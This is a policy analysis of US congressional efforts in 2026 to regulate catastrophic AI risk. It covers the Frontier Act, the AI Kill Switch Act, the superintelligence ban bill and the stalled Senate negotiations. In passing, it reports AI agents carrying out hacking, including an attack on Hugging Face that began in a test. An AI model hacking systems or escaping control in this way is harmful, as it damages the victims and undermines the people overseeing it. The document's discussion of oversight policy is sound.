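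In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote online that AI could "kill us all in a decade." Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also made their fears public. On September 9, according to IAPP, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation." The next day, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him.

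Advocates had wanted this for years, but the two most powerful Republicans weren't persuaded. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation and sent the House home for six weeks. Trump called an AI takeover a "hoax" in a post that compared it to the Russia investigation and his impeachments, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). He also predicted that AI and data centers would do more for the economy than oil or the internet. He treated the warning partly as an attack by his political enemies and partly as a threat to growth, and a better explanation of loss of control would have addressed neither concern. About a week later, he told the United Nations that AI would be renamed "super intelligence," using a term advocates had made familiar to describe something he wanted more of.

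The advocates' allies had also changed since 2025. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter asking Senate leaders for binding safety standards, independent audits and a federal law that lets states go further. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm signed it, and so did Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. Near the top, the letter says that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity." Consumer and family groups had opposed the moratorium for their own reasons, but they were now willing to sign a warning about existential risk. They still asked for more protection of children from chatbots, but only near the end of the letter.

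### What the main bills would do

| Bill and sponsors | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Require audits, risk assessments and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend dangerous work | In the House, where Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Require companies to be able to shut systems down, and let the government order it | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
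| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Have a federal agency write standards for tracking and controlling AI agents | Announced in September, still a proposal in mid-November |
| Klobuchar and Cruz proposal | Make developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the government block unsafe models | No agreed text when talks stalled in late September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new department sets rules | In committee in both chambers |

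The Frontier Act would do the most to regulate AI inside companies. An official in the Commerce Department would license independent organizations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." The power over internal use matters because many advocates most fear a system that its developer hasn't released. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts 11 cosponsors from both parties. The law firm dates the bill to June, when the earlier draft came out, but the sponsors introduced it on July 23.

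As introduced, the Frontier Act would bar states from adding their own duties on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. In November Trahan proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to her changes and that she might go ahead without him. Her version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. Advocates would prefer its provisions, but they might lose the Republican sponsor who could help it pass the Senate.

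The AI Kill Switch Act is easier to explain. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order them to slow a system or shut it down. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

The kill switch bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which people cite to support it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident has to happen outside "structured testing" and involve a system that the company offers to others. The attack began in a test, and the agents used a model OpenAI hadn't released. The bill might also not cover a newly released model until it had earned enough money. An advocate who cites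 the attack when seeking a cosponsor should know about these gaps before a staffer points them out.

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed a milder version, in which companies would control the switch. On September 16 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which lets one senator block a bill. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. He asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that checks prescriptions, and suggested a committee to study superintelligence instead, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay. Paul's objection was about which systems the bill would cover, a detail that careful drafting can fix.

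The Stop Rogue AI Act is the least demanding of the five. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on how organizations should identify the AI agents on their networks, check who built them and monitor what they do. The guidance could help a company notice an intruder, but it wouldn't limit what developers build.

Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Cruz focused on nuclear and biological threats that AI might make worse. Their draft would create a "duty of care," a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company had met it (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). It would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)). On September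 29 both senators said the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026)). In November he was talking about the next Congress.

A bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas came closest to what MIRI and ControlAI want. It would pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. During the pause, companies couldn't even fine-tune such a system. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, and people who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for 20 years, according to The Standard.

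The bill could ban current products as well as a future technology, depending on how the criteria in its definition of superintelligence combine. According to The Standard, the definition covers AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Crowell & Moring list other criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secured computers. Existing systems can already do some of this.

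The superintelligence ban drew support from employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* describes it as unlikely to pass. Still, it gives advocates of a ban a bill to cite, which they lacked two years earlier. If a staffer thinks the ban is too strong, advocates can now ask about the Frontier Act instead.

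### An order and an accord without enforcement

The administration's policy has changed less. Executive Order 14409 includes some measures on national security risks but rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before a company releases a model. In August the White House described a voluntary security framework to a few companies without publishing it. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent a letter asking to see the details.

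Two weeks after the "hoax" post, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, but nothing compels them to do so, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The coalition's letter had asked for audits that were "both mandatory and conducted independently." Advocates could count the accord as a start, but a senator who wants to avoid a vote can now say that the companies have already agreed to audits.

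### Status in December 2026

Democrats will control both chambers in January, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Bills that don't pass before then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Schumer has promised to make AI a top priority. Ted Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose leaders include Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

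Maria Cantwell of Washington may be more important to any one bill, because she is the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat and could become its chair. In October she proposed federal standards and continuous testing for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and listed loss of human control among the dangers (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Some Democrats want a separate committee on AI, but other incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own authority.

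The new majorities still aren't large enough to pass a law over Republican opposition. Ending debate in the Senate would take at least four Republicans if every Democrat agreed. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. Trump has said he favors kill switches, so he may be more likely to sign a bill about shutting systems down than one about licensing.

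By early December, two other AI measures had got further than any bill on loss of control, though neither had become law. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from paying for data centers' electricity. After a scandal about how Nvidia's chips might be reaching China, leaders of both parties in the House supported adding export restrictions to the annual defense bill.

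In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. AFP's statement in October that Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law was therefore slightly too broad. The act's main Senate sponsors, Cruz and Klobuchar, could agree about deepfakes, which had identifiable victims and few defenders, but not about catastrophic risk.

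### Why Congress started paying attention

People in Washington offer several explanations for the change in 2026. The first is that AI did something frightening. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that the summer's hacking incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. Solender notes that Congress does most of its bipartisan work after a crisis, such as the pandemic.

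The attack on Hugging Face alone doesn't explain the timing of the proposals well. The largest wave came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role, although the August recess partly explains the delay. The bills that came two days after the disclosure must have been mostly written before it, which may be why the AI Kill Switch Act fits the attack so poorly.

Coxon's resignation fits the timing better. People close to the negotiations told Semafor that it was the main reason for the Klobuchar and Cruz proposal. Sam Silverman, a technology policy adviser, told the Wall Street Journal that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time (Hindustan Times). But researchers had been testifying to Congress since 2023, so it would be more accurate to say that most politicians hadn't been listening. Coxon's message came days before the company heads called for a slowdown, so nobody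 can tell how much he would have achieved alone.

Insiders also have critics. Cruz took the danger seriously, but he and David Sacks, a White House adviser, shared posts with questions about whether Coxon was working with nonprofits that donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own. The companies' requests for regulation made some members more suspicious of the details. Hawley said "No, no, no" to the companies' proposals, objecting to letting them write the rules or cooperate without fear of antitrust law. He took their warnings as a reason to make them pay for any harm, and in October he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill to make the companies liable for hacking by their AI agents (MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*).

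Advocates want some credit for years of briefings. The best evidence for their claim is that much of the legislation already existed, so when members suddenly wanted to act, they could revise old text. WLRN traces the Klobuchar and Cruz proposal to a bill that Klobuchar introduced with John Thune in 2023. Hawley and Blumenthal were asking for a vote on a 2025 bill to evaluate advanced AI, and the Frontier Act grew out of the June draft. Lieu had been the first sitting legislator to sign a statement on extinction, and Moran had used the June 2025 hearing on China to ask about AI that does its own research.

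None of this shows that an advocate's briefing led to a particular bill. Members also learn from companies, the news and their own staff. Green-Lowe found that Washington's norms discourage groups from naming the offices they helped. ControlAI has briefed 18 members, but it hasn't said which of them went on to sponsor legislation. If advocates recorded what each office believed and planned before a briefing and again a few months later, they would have much better evidence of their influence.

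Public anger also explains some of the change. Bill Foster of Illinois said in September that AI was "consistently one of the top issues" when he talked to voters at home. In an AP-NORC poll that month, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But voters' best-organized complaint is about data centers, and Congress's quickest response has been a bill on electricity costs. Public anger probably better explains why Democratic leaders promise to act on AI in January than why Cruz negotiated over catastrophic risk in September.

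These explanations are partly complementary. The attack gave members an event to describe, the insiders made it hard to dismiss, and existing drafts gave members something to introduce. Voters then gave party leaders a reason to return to the subject after the election. If advocates had a large effect, it was probably on the drafts and on the handful of members who were ready to use them. That work is hard to see in a quiet year, and it doesn't produce a law by itself. Congress was paying more attention to the danger than ever before, but *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Kennedy, who wanted a vote, as saying that passing an AI bill before the midterms "would be impossible."
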